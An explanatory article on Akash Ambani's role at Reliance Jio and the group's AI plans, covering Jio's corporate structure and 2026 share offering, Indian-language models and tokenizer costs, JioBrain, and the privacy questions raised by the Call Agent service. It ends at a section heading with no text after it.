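# Akash Ambani, Reliance Jio and AI for India

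## Akash Ambani's position at Jio and control over its AI work

Akash Ambani is an Indian business executive who chairs Reliance Jio Infocomm, India's largest telecom operator. Since April 2026 he has also been managing director of its parent company, Jio Platforms. Both companies belong to Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that his father, Mukesh Ambani, chairs. Since 2023 Akash Ambani has argued in public that India needs cheap AI that works in Indian languages, and has promised that Jio will supply much of it.

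Ambani's remarks matter because Jio has so many customers. At Reliance Industries' annual general meeting in June 2026, he said Jio had 524 million users (*Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026*, 2026). That is about a third of India's population, though some people hold more than one connection. The brokerage Nomura credits Jio with 42% of the country's wireless subscribers and 60% of its data traffic, according to Prokerala's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026). Jio can put a Hindi chatbot into an app its customers already have, or into the phone network itself, while a start-up would have to find users. The same scale makes Ambani's promises expensive to keep, since a free service for every Jio customer would have to serve half a billion people.

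### The companies and Ambani's posts

Reliance Industries is the group's parent company. It refines oil, makes petrochemicals, runs India's largest retail business and owns film and television businesses. Its revenue in the year to March 2026 was ₹11.76 lakh crore, or $124 billion. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a lakh crore is a trillion. At the October 2026 exchange rate, one crore rupees was worth about $105,000.) Akash Ambani sits on the board, as do his siblings Isha and Anant.

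Jio Platforms, one level down, is the holding company for the group's telecom and digital business. It brings in about an eighth of the group's revenue but more than a third of its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and depreciation). Ambani became its managing director on 9 April 2026 for a five-year term, according to a regulatory filing reported in Rediff's *Akash Ambani named MD of Jio Platforms for 5 years* (2026). Indian company law gives a managing director substantial powers of management, so this is an executive job, unlike a seat on the board. Jio Platforms also has a separate chief executive, Pankaj Pawar.

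Mukesh Ambani is the non-executive chairman of Jio Platforms. The company's draft prospectus of June 2026 lists ten directors, seven of whom also sit on the board of its parent, Reliance Industries: the four Ambanis and three of the five independent directors. It is hard to imagine this board refusing something Reliance badly wanted.

Reliance Jio Infocomm, a subsidiary of Jio Platforms, is the telecom operator that holds the licences and radio spectrum and serves the 524 million customers. Ambani joined the operator's board as a non-executive director in October 2014, two years before the service launched, and became chairman in June 2022. According to his official Reliance Industries biography, he also sits on the operator's executive committee and works closely on products and apps. That account fits what he tends to present on stage, though company biographies flatter their subjects.

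The newest of the companies is Reliance Intelligence, which Reliance Industries announced in August 2025 as its AI business. Infyner's *Reliance Intelligence Limited*, a summary of company-register data, gives 9 September 2025 as the date of incorporation and lists three directors: Kiran Thomas, Anish Shah and Akash Ambani. It is unclear who the chief executive is, or whether there is one. The paid-up share capital in late May 2026 was ₹3 crore, roughly $300,000. That is too little to build a data centre, so the money has to come from the parent company, partners or lenders.

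### What lies inside the listed company

Reliance Intelligence belongs to Reliance Industries, not to Jio Platforms, so people who buy shares in Jio Platforms, a listed company since October 2026, do not get a stake in the AI company. Reliance Industries set it up as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to *Reliance releases AGM report, forms alliances to increase AI adoption*. It could not be wholly owned by the parent if it were held through Jio Platforms, because outsiders own about a third of Jio Platforms. In Business Today's *Jio Platforms IPO* (2026), Nomura likewise counts growth of the AI business among the things that could lift the shares of Reliance Industries once Jio has its own listing.

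Reliance Enterprise Intelligence, a joint venture with Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, is also outside Jio. It sells AI to Indian businesses. Reliance Industries' *REIL CEO Appointment Media Release* (2026) lists the partners as Reliance Intelligence and a Meta subsidiary, and exchange4media's *Reliance Enterprise Intelligence appoints Parminder Singh as CEO* (2026) puts their stakes at 70% and 30%.

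Jio Platforms has AI of its own. Outlook Money's *Straight out of science fiction* notes that the draft prospectus describes JioBrain, a platform for adding machine learning to telecom and business networks, as the company's proprietary technology. The customer apps and network automation are also the company's own.

A shareholder cannot tell from the "Jio" name alone which Reliance company owns a service or will book its revenue. Business Standard's *Jio IPO* explains that the parent owns the trademark and that group companies outside Jio Platforms also use it. In June 2026, Ambani listed JioBharatIQ and JioHealthIQ as applications that would run on Reliance Intelligence's computers. In its draft prospectus, Jio Platforms names both the shared brand and its dependence on agreements with other Reliance companies as risks.

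Jio and Reliance Intelligence need each other. When Reliance Industries launched the AI company, TelecomTV's *India's Reliance forms new AI subsidiary* predicted that Jio Platforms would play a key role in enabling it and spreading its services. Ambani has some leverage over Reliance Intelligence beyond his seat on its board, because he manages its route to customers.

### How Mukesh and Akash Ambani divide the work

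Who announced what at Reliance's shareholder meetings is a rough guide to how authority has moved. Mukesh Ambani presented JioBrain to shareholders in 2024, and in August 2025 he again made the large announcements himself. Zawya's *Ambani's Reliance plans to take Jio public by 2026, chairman says* (2025) reports two from that meeting, the plan to list Jio and the new AI unit with Google and Meta as partners. Akash Ambani spoke at the same meeting, where he was introduced as the one "who spearheads Jio". His part in Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2025* (2025) covers customer numbers, broadband, Jio's home-grown 5G technology and product demonstrations.

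In June 2026, Mukesh Ambani still set the aim, a profitable AI business serving consumers, companies and governments, and named the partners, but Akash Ambani now presented the details. Mukesh told shareholders that Reliance Intelligence was moving into execution, "the details of which will be provided by Akash". Akash then gave the timetable for the data centre, the state of the partnerships and the list of planned services. He spoke as managing director of Jio Platforms, which does not own Reliance Intelligence. Similarly, when the Meta venture hired Parminder Singh, who had worked at Google, Apple, Twitter and IBM, as its first chief executive in April, Akash Ambani commented on the appointment, and exchange4media identified him as chairman of the telecom operator.

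This is decent evidence that Akash Ambani now oversees the execution of the AI plan, but weaker evidence that he decides its size. An AGM is scripted, and this one took place on the day the Jio Platforms board approved the draft prospectus, when Mukesh Ambani had every reason to promote the next generation. He also told shareholders that Isha, Akash and Anant were heading the listing process, but The Week's *Inside Project Jupiter* (2026), an account of how the group prepared the offering, gives the leading role to V. Srikanth, the chief financial officer of Reliance Industries. Both descriptions can be true, but the difference between them suggests some caution about what "heading" means.

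The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) treats AI as the father's own next bet, and the ownership of Reliance Intelligence supports that view. The most likely reading is that Akash Ambani runs delivery while Mukesh Ambani controls the budget. If Akash Ambani promises a new feature in a Jio app, the company he manages can build it, but if he promises cheap computing power from Reliance Intelligence, he is speaking for a company where he is one of three directors and the parent makes the final decisions on spending.

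### The share offering of October 2026

In 2019, Mukesh Ambani first talked of listing Jio within five years, and in 2025 he set a new target of the first half of 2026. The company missed that target by a few months. It took orders for shares from 21 to 23 October, at a target valuation of ₹10.3 lakh crore, or $108.25 billion, according to the Reuters report in VCCircle's *Mukesh Ambani's Jio files updated prospectus for record India IPO* (2026).

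Jio Platforms raised ₹30,213 crore by selling 270 million new shares at ₹1,119 each. The National's *Reliance's Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026) reports the total as $3.1 billion, a record for an Indian IPO. The planners first considered letting existing investors sell, but switched to new shares only so that all the money would go to the company. The offering barely changed who controls the company, since the new shares are just under 3% of the enlarged total. If existing holders bought none of them, Reliance Industries' stake fell from 66.4% to about 64.5%, Meta's from 10% to 9.7%, and Google's from 7.7% to 7.5%. Meta and Google had bought their stakes in a 2020 fundraising, as Outlook Money's *Jio Platforms IPO* recounts, and both are now also partners of Reliance Intelligence.

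Very little of the money from the offering is for AI. Up to ₹27,500 crore, or 91% of the total, goes to repaying the telecom operator's borrowings, and the rest, after costs, to general corporate purposes. In an interview with the news agency PTI, published by Free Press Journal as *'The Network Is Our Technology'* (2026), Ambani argued that the offering would leave more room to invest in 5G, broadband, AI and cloud services. Repaying debt does leave more room, but net debt in March 2026 was only 0.36 times a year's EBITDA, so it probably wasn't holding back AI spending.

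In the same interview, Ambani presented Jio as a technology company. "Connectivity was the first product we built on that platform," he said, with digital services, AI and cloud as the next layers. Investors ordered 22 times the shares on offer. The shares opened at ₹1,358 when trading began on 28 October, according to Kumar (2026) in *Jio Shares Lists At 21% Premium; Market Cap Hits ₹12.5 Lakh Crore*. They closed at ₹1,417, nearly 27% above the issue price, according to MK (2026) in *Jio Platforms ends debut 27% up, m-cap tops Rs 13 lakh crore*. That valued the company at $137 billion, the top of the range that The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026) had given in June, before the company settled on a lower price. Nomura based its case for the shares that day on Jio's power to raise phone tariffs, and its target price of ₹1,340 was below the opening price, so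 the rise should not be read as a judgement on Ambani's AI plans.

### The AI terms in Ambani's speeches

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and how well it does this in a given language depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on.

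To train a model, computers work through the text and adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. This can take months and cost a great deal for each new version. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. Each answer costs little, but the total rises with the number of users and questions. If each of Jio's 524 million customers asked ten questions a day, someone would have to pay for more than five billion answers daily. A company can run inference on a very large scale without having trained a model itself.

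Both jobs run on GPUs, or graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia is the leading maker, and its chips get faster with each generation, so companies often state their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In June 2026 Ambani said that the first fleet of newer chips at Reliance Intelligence equalled more than 75,000 H100s "on an AI-inference basis", and that capacity could grow to over 200,000. Newer chips usually gain more on inference than on training, so the same machines would probably equal fewer H100s for training.

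Sovereign AI is the loosest of these terms. It generally means AI whose computers, data and control stay within a country, but speakers differ on whether the model must also be domestic. At the June meeting, Mukesh Ambani said that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere". Minutes later, Akash Ambani promised Indian companies "sovereign hosting within India", right after describing a venture that offers them Llama, which Meta developed in the United States. "Sovereign" here refers to where the computers are and who controls the data, not to who made the model. A domestic model is harder to promise, and Akash Ambani had already promised one, Bharat GPT, in December 2023.

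## Bharat GPT and the promise of Indian-language models

### The announcement at Techfest

Ambani announced Bharat GPT on 27 December 2023 at Techfest, the annual technology festival of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. In an on-stage conversation, he said Jio was "working on a project with IIT Bombay to launch a Bharat GPT programme", according to Outlook Business' *Jio Working On 'Bharat GPT' With IIT-B; To Launch OS For Televisions*. He gave no details, but listeners could reasonably expect an Indian ChatGPT, since Bharat is the Hindi name for India and GPT is the name of OpenAI's models.

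Speaking about AI more generally, Ambani said Jio would launch it both as a separate business and "horizontally across all our sectors", with products in media, commerce, communication and devices. He also said AI stood for "all included". *Akash Ambani on Artificial Intelligence, 'Bharat GPT' And The Exciting Road Ahead*, by Bhandari, gives a longer quotation in which he links that slogan to social good and to delivering AI "in forms of consumable products and services". Bharat GPT can reasonably be judged against those aims too.

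The same day, a person close to the company told Inc42 that the talks were still preliminary and that Jio and IIT Bombay had no agreement (*Reliance Jio Working With IIT-Bombay To Launch Bharat GPT*). Mutha (2023), in *From Repetitive to Visionary*, also reported that they had signed nothing, and that IIT Bombay already had a project called BharatGPT, run by a consortium under Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a professor there. Jio was discussing what it might contribute. Ambani was probably describing a project that Jio hoped to join, though anyone in the hall would have thought Jio was well into building one.

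One student in the audience told Mutha, "It was repetitive; could have been more interesting," while others liked Ambani's advice to try fast and fail faster.

Bharat GPT was also the group's second such announcement in four months. In September 2023, Reliance announced a partnership with Nvidia to build a model trained on Indian languages, according to The Economist.

### Hanooman and BharatGen

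Eight weeks after Techfest, Seetha Mahalaxmi Healthcare (SML) presented a set of models called Hanooman at an industry conference in Mumbai. Its press release, which Lokmat Times published as *SML & BharatGPT Ecosystem Unveils 'Hanooman'* (2024), describes the models as a collaboration with IIT Bombay's BharatGPT group. In a demonstration video, a motorcycle mechanic asked the system a question in Tamil and a banker spoke to it in Hindi.

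The press soon linked Hanooman to the Ambani name. Deccan Herald's *Ambani-backed AI model Hanooman to launch this March* reports that Reliance Jio Infocomm and the Indian government backed the work. Pillai (2024), in *4 Key Features About Reliance's New AI Hanooman*, went much further, writing that Reliance Industries had developed Hanooman, that Mukesh Ambani had introduced it and that SML was his company.

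The last of these is wrong. SML's founder is Vishnu Vardhan, and in spring 2024 SML agreed to share ownership of Hanooman with 3AI Holding, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to Outlook Business' *Gen AI Platform Hanooman Enters Into Partnership*. When the free version launched, 3AI's managing director spoke on Hanooman's behalf in CXOToday's *From India to the World*.

Jio's role in Hanooman is unclear. "Backed" could mean money, computing time or general support for the IIT consortium. There is no known record of a Jio stake, and SML and 3AI own Hanooman jointly, with no obvious share left for Jio. Deccan Herald's report is some evidence of a link, but not enough to count Hanooman as the product Ambani announced. CoRover, a chatbot company in Bengaluru, adds to the confusion with its own product called BharatGPT.

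BharatGen has produced more than the other projects. The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* presented it as a set of models for language, speech and images that would improve public services. IIT Bombay leads it, with eight other institutes, and Ganesh Ramakrishnan is again the professor in charge, so it looks like the successor to the BharatGPT consortium. The government funds it, first with ₹235 crore (about $25 million) through a technology hub at IIT Bombay and later with another ₹1,058 crore (about $111 million) from the IndiaAI Mission. These figures come from the department's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen"*, which lists IBM, the software company Zoho and the trade association NASSCOM as industry partners, but not Jio.

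BharatGen has released Param-1, a text model with 2.9 billion parameters (internal numbers); Patram, which reads documents; and two smaller models that recognise and produce speech. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the project showed Param 2, which has 17 billion parameters and works in 22 Indian languages. Jio also had a stand there, and Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) mentions the company's smart glasses, its holograms of Krishna and Arjuna, and a display on the making of an AI-produced *Mahabharat* series.

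There is no known record of Jio and IIT Bombay ever releasing a language model together, as Bharat GPT or under any other name.

### What "native" could mean

Ambani returned to Indian-language AI at the Reliance shareholder meeting in June 2026. He said global platforms "build in English and translate later", whereas Jio was building AI "natively in Indian languages". A Marathi farmer or a Tamil student would get an AI that "thinks and replies in their language", according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026). He did not name a model, give its size or cite a test score.

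"Native" has no agreed meaning for Indian-language models, and judged by training text it is a matter of degree. Even a model designed around Indian languages may be trained mostly on English. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a model trained from scratch on only Hindi and English, with 25% of the text reserved for Indian languages, so about a quarter of the text was Hindi and the rest English. Developers have good reasons for such a mix, since far more text exists in English, including most technical writing.

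Developers next choose how to split text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, gives the most common sequences in its sample text their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word becomes one token while a common Hindi word becomes several. Developers who rent out models charge by the token, so a question in Hindi costs more than the same question in English.

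*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared token counts for 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into many languages. With the tokenizer that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, the average sentence took 26 tokens in English, about 41 in Hindi and about 52 in Tamil. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million output tokens, a service that writes a million such sentences pays $261 in English, $410 in Hindi and $517 in Tamil. Hindi and Tamil users also wait longer, because the model produces its answer one token at a time.

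Text in other languages used to need far more tokens than the same text in English, and in some languages it still does. The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every English token. Sarvam AI is an Indian start-up that trains its own models.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
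| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Ambani has a point here. OpenAI fixed most of the problem for Hindi but almost none of it for Santali, which has millions of speakers and is one of India's 22 official languages. A developer that cares about Santali can bring the ratio below two.

A company can get some of this benefit without training a model from scratch, though. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that extending an existing tokenizer cut Tamil from 3.77 tokens per word to 2.29, and Hindi from 2.05 to 1.66. The price per token matters more than the number of tokens. In Arimbur and colleagues' example of a customer-support chatbot, running it in English cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, a larger difference than any Hindi or Tamil tokenizer makes.

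Many of the people Ambani has in mind will talk to an AI rather than type, so developers also need recordings of real accents and dialects, including Hindi mixed with English words, to train speech recognisers. BharatGen's speech-producing model covered nine Indian languages when the minister visited, well short of 22. Jio might have an advantage here because its network carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day. But Ambani did not say that Jio trains on customers' calls, and doing so would raise privacy problems.

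The last step is testing. Many tests of Hindi are translated from English, which can reward a model for knowing American school subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test for which 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions directly in 12 languages, on subjects such as food, law and literature. One of the languages is Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, so the test is harder for OpenAI's models than for other companies'.

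### Do global models translate from English?

Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude are trained on text in many languages, and they write Hindi directly, without first writing an English answer and translating it. Ambani's description of his competitors is therefore wrong if taken literally.

A looser and more interesting version of the claim is that these models think in English even when they write Hindi. Several studies found something like this. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises them as showing that models such as Meta's Llama 2 seem to pass through English in the middle of their calculations, whatever the input or output language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how far the result depends on the method. A model processes text in many layers, and researchers can examine its half-finished state at a middle layer. They see a lot of English if they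 convert that state straight into words, but much less if they compare it with the states that each language typically produces. Signs of English were also weaker in models with more multilingual training.

So the answer depends on the model and the measurement method. Older Llama models had the worst results, and Reliance's joint venture with Meta offers models from the Llama family to Indian businesses.

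*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models did better on factual questions in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. If the models worked in English internally, translating the questions into English first should have helped, or at least done no harm.

Scores on Indian-language tests also count against Ambani's contrast. Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 94 points, Claude Opus 4.6 92 and GPT-5 91 on the Hindi part of its multilingual index. Their developers have all released stronger models since.

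*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison most directly relevant to the native-language claim. It tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, a general model that anyone can download, and Sarvam 30B, which its developer trained with Indian languages in mind, on 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and similar subjects. Gemma got 67% right in Hindi and 57% in Tamil, while Sarvam's results by subject work out at about 39% and 33%. Gemma did better in Hindi than in English, where it scored 62%, but Sarvam did ten points worse in Hindi than in English.

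I would not read too much into the size of that gap, a cautious reader might say, and there are grounds for the caution.

Sarvam 30B uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs little compute to run. The grader was a Google model, like Gemma 4, but plain text matching produced nearly the same ranking on the English questions. Gemma 4 also beat the much larger Sarvam 105B, 0.86 to 0.77, on the multiple-choice part of *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages.

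Global models still have weaknesses in Indian languages. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), models had to turn ordinary questions into database queries, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6.5 points lower in five Indian languages than in English. Sarvam 105B had a 7-point gap, so training for Indian languages had not removed it.

Many Indians also type their languages in Latin letters. When *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested models on this kind of text in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got sharply worse outside Hindi. The paper's larger point is that poor writing can still get acceptable automatic scores.

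A good Indian-built model could still be worth having for its price, for control over it, or for languages like Santali. The evidence doesn't support the idea that building for India first already produces better Hindi or Tamil than Google does.

### Whose models Jio's customers use

Jio is missing from these comparisons. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, surveyed Indian models with public test scores in August 2026. They covered Sarvam, BharatGen, Krutrim and others, but listed no Jio model. They warn that their method cannot detect a model whose developer publishes no scores, so Jio may have one. JioBrain is the company's own technology, but it is not a language model.

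The most visible AI product Jio has given its customers comes from Google. Under a deal announced on 30 October 2025, customers on Jio's unlimited 5G plans get 18 months of Google AI Pro at no extra cost. According to *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025), the package at launch included more use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and two terabytes of storage. The offer began with users aged 18 to 25, who activate it in the MyJio app.

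The companies value the plan at ₹35,100 per user, or ₹1,950 a month. The free period ends around the end of April 2027 for the first people who signed up. In June 2026 Ambani said the plan was already accessible to "hundreds of millions of Jio users", which describes eligibility rather than use.

Reliance Industries says in *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025) that, as part of the deal, Reliance Intelligence will also help Google Cloud supply Indian organisations with AI chips and will promote Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies.

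Meta's models reach businesses through Reliance Enterprise Intelligence, the joint venture in which Meta holds 30%. In August 2025, the partners announced an initial investment of about $100 million, according to Zawya's *Ambani's Reliance plans to take Jio public by 2026*. The Economist says Meta's stake is in Reliance Intelligence itself, but probably means this venture. Meta lets companies download Llama, so the venture can run it on computers in India and train it further on Indian-language text.

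Ambani promised these customers "full model transparency and portability". The promise of portability is believable, since a business can move a downloaded model to another host, but full transparency is harder to believe because Meta does not publish the text it trained Llama on. Agarwal and Jain divide Indian development into three tiers and put foreign models adapted for India in the lowest, which would include a Hindi assistant built on Llama.

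Reliance's streaming service, JioHotstar, also uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to help viewers find something to watch. The company says the feature recognises Indian accents and regional languages.

Ambani praised Google's and Meta's models to shareholders, then a few minutes later criticised global platforms for building in English. The two statements would be consistent if Jio were using foreign models while training its own, but he didn't say it was. Nor did he or his colleagues say which model will answer when a customer says "Hey Jio" during a phone call, or which will run JioBharatIQ, the planned assistant for every Indian. In its draft prospectus, Jio Platforms says it offers consumers "access to" AI assistants, which could mean Jio's own models or another company's.

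## JioBrain and the AI services shown to shareholders

### How JioBrain works

Jio introduced JioBrain, its own machine-learning platform for telecom and business networks, in February 2024. Mukesh Ambani described it to shareholders that August as a suite of tools covering "the entire AI lifecycle", according to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2024* (2024). That would normally mean preparing data, training a model, deploying it and checking that it keeps working.

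He gave no technical detail, but telecom companies use machine learning in broadly similar ways. For example, a mobile mast that gets overloaded every evening constantly reports its number of connected phones, their signal strength, their data use and the number of dropped calls. A platform like JioBrain collects these reports from thousands of masts, and engineers train a model on months of them to predict where congestion will occur. They usually train it in a central data centre, because training needs a lot of computing power and records from many places.

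The finished model can run in the same data centre if it only has to forecast tomorrow's traffic. If it has to react within a fraction of a second, it should run at the network edge, on a smaller computer near the mast. The operator gets a forecast, a warning that some equipment is about to fail, or new settings that shift phones to a less busy mast. An engineer can approve the new settings, or the network's management software can apply them automatically. A factory could use a model in the same way with readings from its machines.

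Jio says that operators and businesses can add JioBrain without overhauling their networks. This is plausible, since network equipment already reports data to management software and takes commands from it. JioBrain can connect to that software without changes to the masts. Installation is probably easiest at Jio, whose own engineers wrote its 5G software and management systems. Another operator, with equipment from several suppliers, might first have to convert all the data into a common format, which can be a big job.

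### Who uses JioBrain?

In 2024, Mukesh Ambani planned to perfect JioBrain inside Jio, spread it to other Reliance companies and then sell it to outside businesses. In February 2025, Akash Ambani promised it to those businesses "in the coming quarters". Seven quarters later, it is unclear whether any outside business has it.

Neither man mentioned JioBrain at the shareholder meetings of 2025 and 2026, but the name is still in use. Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2025* (2025) lists an industry award for it, and Business Standard reports that Jio's draft prospectus described network automation through JioBrain as one of the company's strengths. At the 2026 meeting, Akash Ambani said that "AI-native network management" was already making Jio's network more efficient. That is probably JioBrain, or at least includes it. He also described AI at Reliance's shops and refineries, but didn't say whether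 any of it ran on JioBrain.

Jio Platforms reports its whole business as a single segment, so its accounts will not show whether JioBrain has outside customers or what it earns, if anything. In its draft prospectus, the company says it offers businesses "AI enterprise suite products", which could include JioBrain. Reliance may also have changed its plan. Its venture with Meta now sells AI to companies, which leaves JioBrain less of a role outside the telecom industry.

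### From Phonecall AI to Call Agent

Akash Ambani and Kiran Thomas, both now directors of Reliance Intelligence, demonstrated a consumer product called Jio Phonecall AI at the August 2024 meeting. During a call, a customer would add the service's phone number as a third participant, wait for a welcome message and press 1 to start recording. The software would transcribe the conversation, summarise it and, if asked, translate it. Pressing 2 would pause the transcription and pressing 3 would end it.

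Ambani said this would also keep people with impaired hearing from being left out of important discussions. To take part, they would need to see the text while others were speaking, but he and Thomas described only transcripts stored in the cloud. They gave no launch date, and the service did not come up at the 2025 meeting.

In June 2026 Ambani presented what looks like its replacement, Jio Call Agent. He said customers would not need to download an app or add a number, according to Reliance Industries. A customer says "Hey Jio" during a call and an AI agent joins. It can transcribe the call, send round a summary and make bookings, but translation was no longer among the listed features.

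Suppose Meera, a Jio customer, phones her brother Rohan, who uses another network, and says "Hey Jio" to start Call Agent. Jio's network carries all calls as internet data, so software can fairly easily copy the sound to an AI system. But software also has to detect the wake phrase. On a smart speaker, a small program in the device listens for it. Call Agent needs no app, so the listening probably has to happen inside Jio's network, before Meera has asked for anything.

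Jio's 20 billion minutes of calls a day work out to about 14 million calls at any moment, if the company counts each call once. Listening for two words on all of them would be expensive and intrusive. Jio could instead listen only to customers who have switched the feature on, and not to the people they are talking to, since the two voices normally travel separately. Ambani did not say which method Jio will use.

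Once the agent has joined, it transcribes what Meera and Rohan say. Ambani said it could tell apart up to ten speakers on a conference call and record each in their own language. Telling speakers apart is fairly easy when everyone has their own line, because the network can identify which line each voice comes from, but it is harder when five relatives share one speakerphone. After the call, every participant gets a summary with action items and reminders, so if the agent transcribes "Sunday" as "Saturday", the whole family gets the wrong day.

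Meera then asks the agent to reserve a table. It has to choose a restaurant, pass on her name and the time, and perhaps pay a deposit. Jio needs agreements with booking companies or access to Meera's accounts to do this, and Ambani named no partners. The agent also has to decide whose instructions to follow, since Rohan might say "just book it" while Meera is still making up her mind.

Ambani gave no price either. If each call minute cost a tenth of a US cent to process, which is only an assumption, running 1% of Jio's call minutes through the agent would cost $73 million a year. Jio Platforms, which made a profit of $3.2 billion last year, could afford that. Running a quarter of all minutes through it would cost $1.8 billion, more than half the profit.

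### Consent and the recording

Ambani said the agent would join "always only with your consent". India TV News' *Reliance Jio introduces Smart MyJio Assistant, AI-powered calling and TeleFrame Home platform* (2026) also reports that the company promised a focus on privacy and consent. "Your consent" seems to mean Meera's, but Rohan is also on the call and may not want a phone company to write down what he says.

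Phonecall AI handled this reasonably well by announcing from time to time that it was recording. Ambani did not mention any such announcement for Call Agent. Jio may well include one, but because people start Call Agent by saying two words, they can more easily do so without the others noticing.

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, generally requires consent from the person whose data a company uses. That consent must be free, specific and informed, and given through a clear action after the person is told what the data is for. Rohan's words are his personal data, so Meera can't consent for him. The act exempts individuals who handle data for personal or domestic purposes, which should cover Meera's notes about the dinner. The exemption probably doesn't cover Jio, which processes the call as a business.

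Jio might have another legal basis, because the act lets companies use data that people provide voluntarily for a stated purpose, unless they object. If Rohan hears that Jio is transcribing the call and keeps talking, Jio can argue that he has provided his words voluntarily. That argument is much weaker if he hears nothing, so an audible announcement would help Jio as well as Rohan.

These duties may not apply when Call Agent launches, because the government's detailed rules, published in November 2025, give companies until May 2027 to comply with most of the act. It would still be odd to design a service for half a billion people without these duties in mind, since any gap would last only a few months.

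Another problem is how Jio stores and uses call recordings. Phonecall AI was to keep recordings, transcripts and translations in the customer's Jio cloud storage. For Call Agent, Ambani did not say whether Jio keeps the sound or only the text, for how long, or whether it may train models on either. In 2024, Mukesh Ambani promised to host Jio's AI services within India and follow Indian privacy rules. Keeping a transcript in India protects it from some foreign demands but doesn't determine who at Jio can read it. Indian telecom law also allows the government to order interception on grounds such as public safety, and a stored transcript is far easier to search than an unrecorded call.

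People can withdraw their consent under the act, and a company must then normally erase their data. Jio could delete its own copy of a conference call, but it could not recall a summary already sent to nine other people. The act's highest fine is ₹250 crore (about $26 million), less than 1% of Jio Platforms' annual profit, and losing customers' trust would probably cost Jio more.

### Cloud storage, glasses and household agents

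Jio AI Cloud is the best example of a service that reached customers. Mukesh Ambani announced it in August 2024, with up to 100 GB of free storage for each Jio user from Diwali, around the end of October. A year later, Reliance Industries put the number of users at more than 40 million. That was about 8% of Jio's customers at the time.

Much of the product is ordinary online storage. Jio gives it away because of what Mukesh Ambani called "Connected Intelligence". If people's photos and documents are in Jio's cloud, AI running there can work with them, even when the customer has a cheap phone. In August 2025, Thomas showed features that would do this, such as finding photos of last year's Ganesh festival from a spoken request, filing receipts under bills and turning pictures into short videos. He said they would be out very soon.

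At the same meeting, Ambani and Thomas showed JioFrames, smart glasses with a camera, speakers and a voice assistant in several Indian languages. The wearer could ask about a landmark or get cooking instructions, and photos and videos would go straight to Jio AI Cloud. Like Call Agent, the glasses could record people who had not agreed to the terms. JioFrames had no launch date.

They also presented JioPC, a computer that runs in Jio's data centres and appears on a television through a set-top box. The customer connects a keyboard and pays for what they use. JioPC is mainly a rented computer on which people can use AI tools, though Jio called it "AI-ready".

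Thomas presented two more products in June 2026. The first would turn MyJio, the app for recharging and checking balances, into an AI agent. A customer moving to a new city would tell the agent, which would make the necessary changes. It could also choose a roaming pack or activate an eSIM, a SIM card built into the phone, after an identity check. Thomas said the app had over 600 million users. Jio has fewer customers than that, so the figure may include former customers or people counted twice.

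The MyJio agent is less ambitious than Call Agent but more likely to work soon. Most of its tasks involve Jio's own systems, so the company does not have to persuade a restaurant or taxi firm to cooperate. Thomas also gave it clearer limits than Ambani gave Call Agent, saying it would log every action and ask for confirmation before any payment. A security engineer might reasonably want strong checks on SIM activation too, because criminals who take over a phone number can receive the victim's bank codes. Outlook Money reports that Jio Platforms lists AI-driven malfunctions among the risks in its draft prospectus.

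The second product, Jio TeleFrame, is a set of AI agents for the home, with separate ones for tasks such as shopping, entertainment, care and receiving guests. Thomas said they would know the family, its routines and "the room around you", always with permission. They would presumably need microphones or cameras, and a record of what people do at home. This is especially difficult with children, because the 2023 act treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires a parent's verifiable consent and generally forbids companies to track children's behaviour.

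Ambani also presented AI features for the streaming service JioHotstar. In 2025 these included RIYA, a voice search assistant, and Voice Print, which would clone actors' voices and adjust their lip movements to dub them into other Indian languages. In 2026 he added JAMS, a studio for producing films and series with AI.

### The five services

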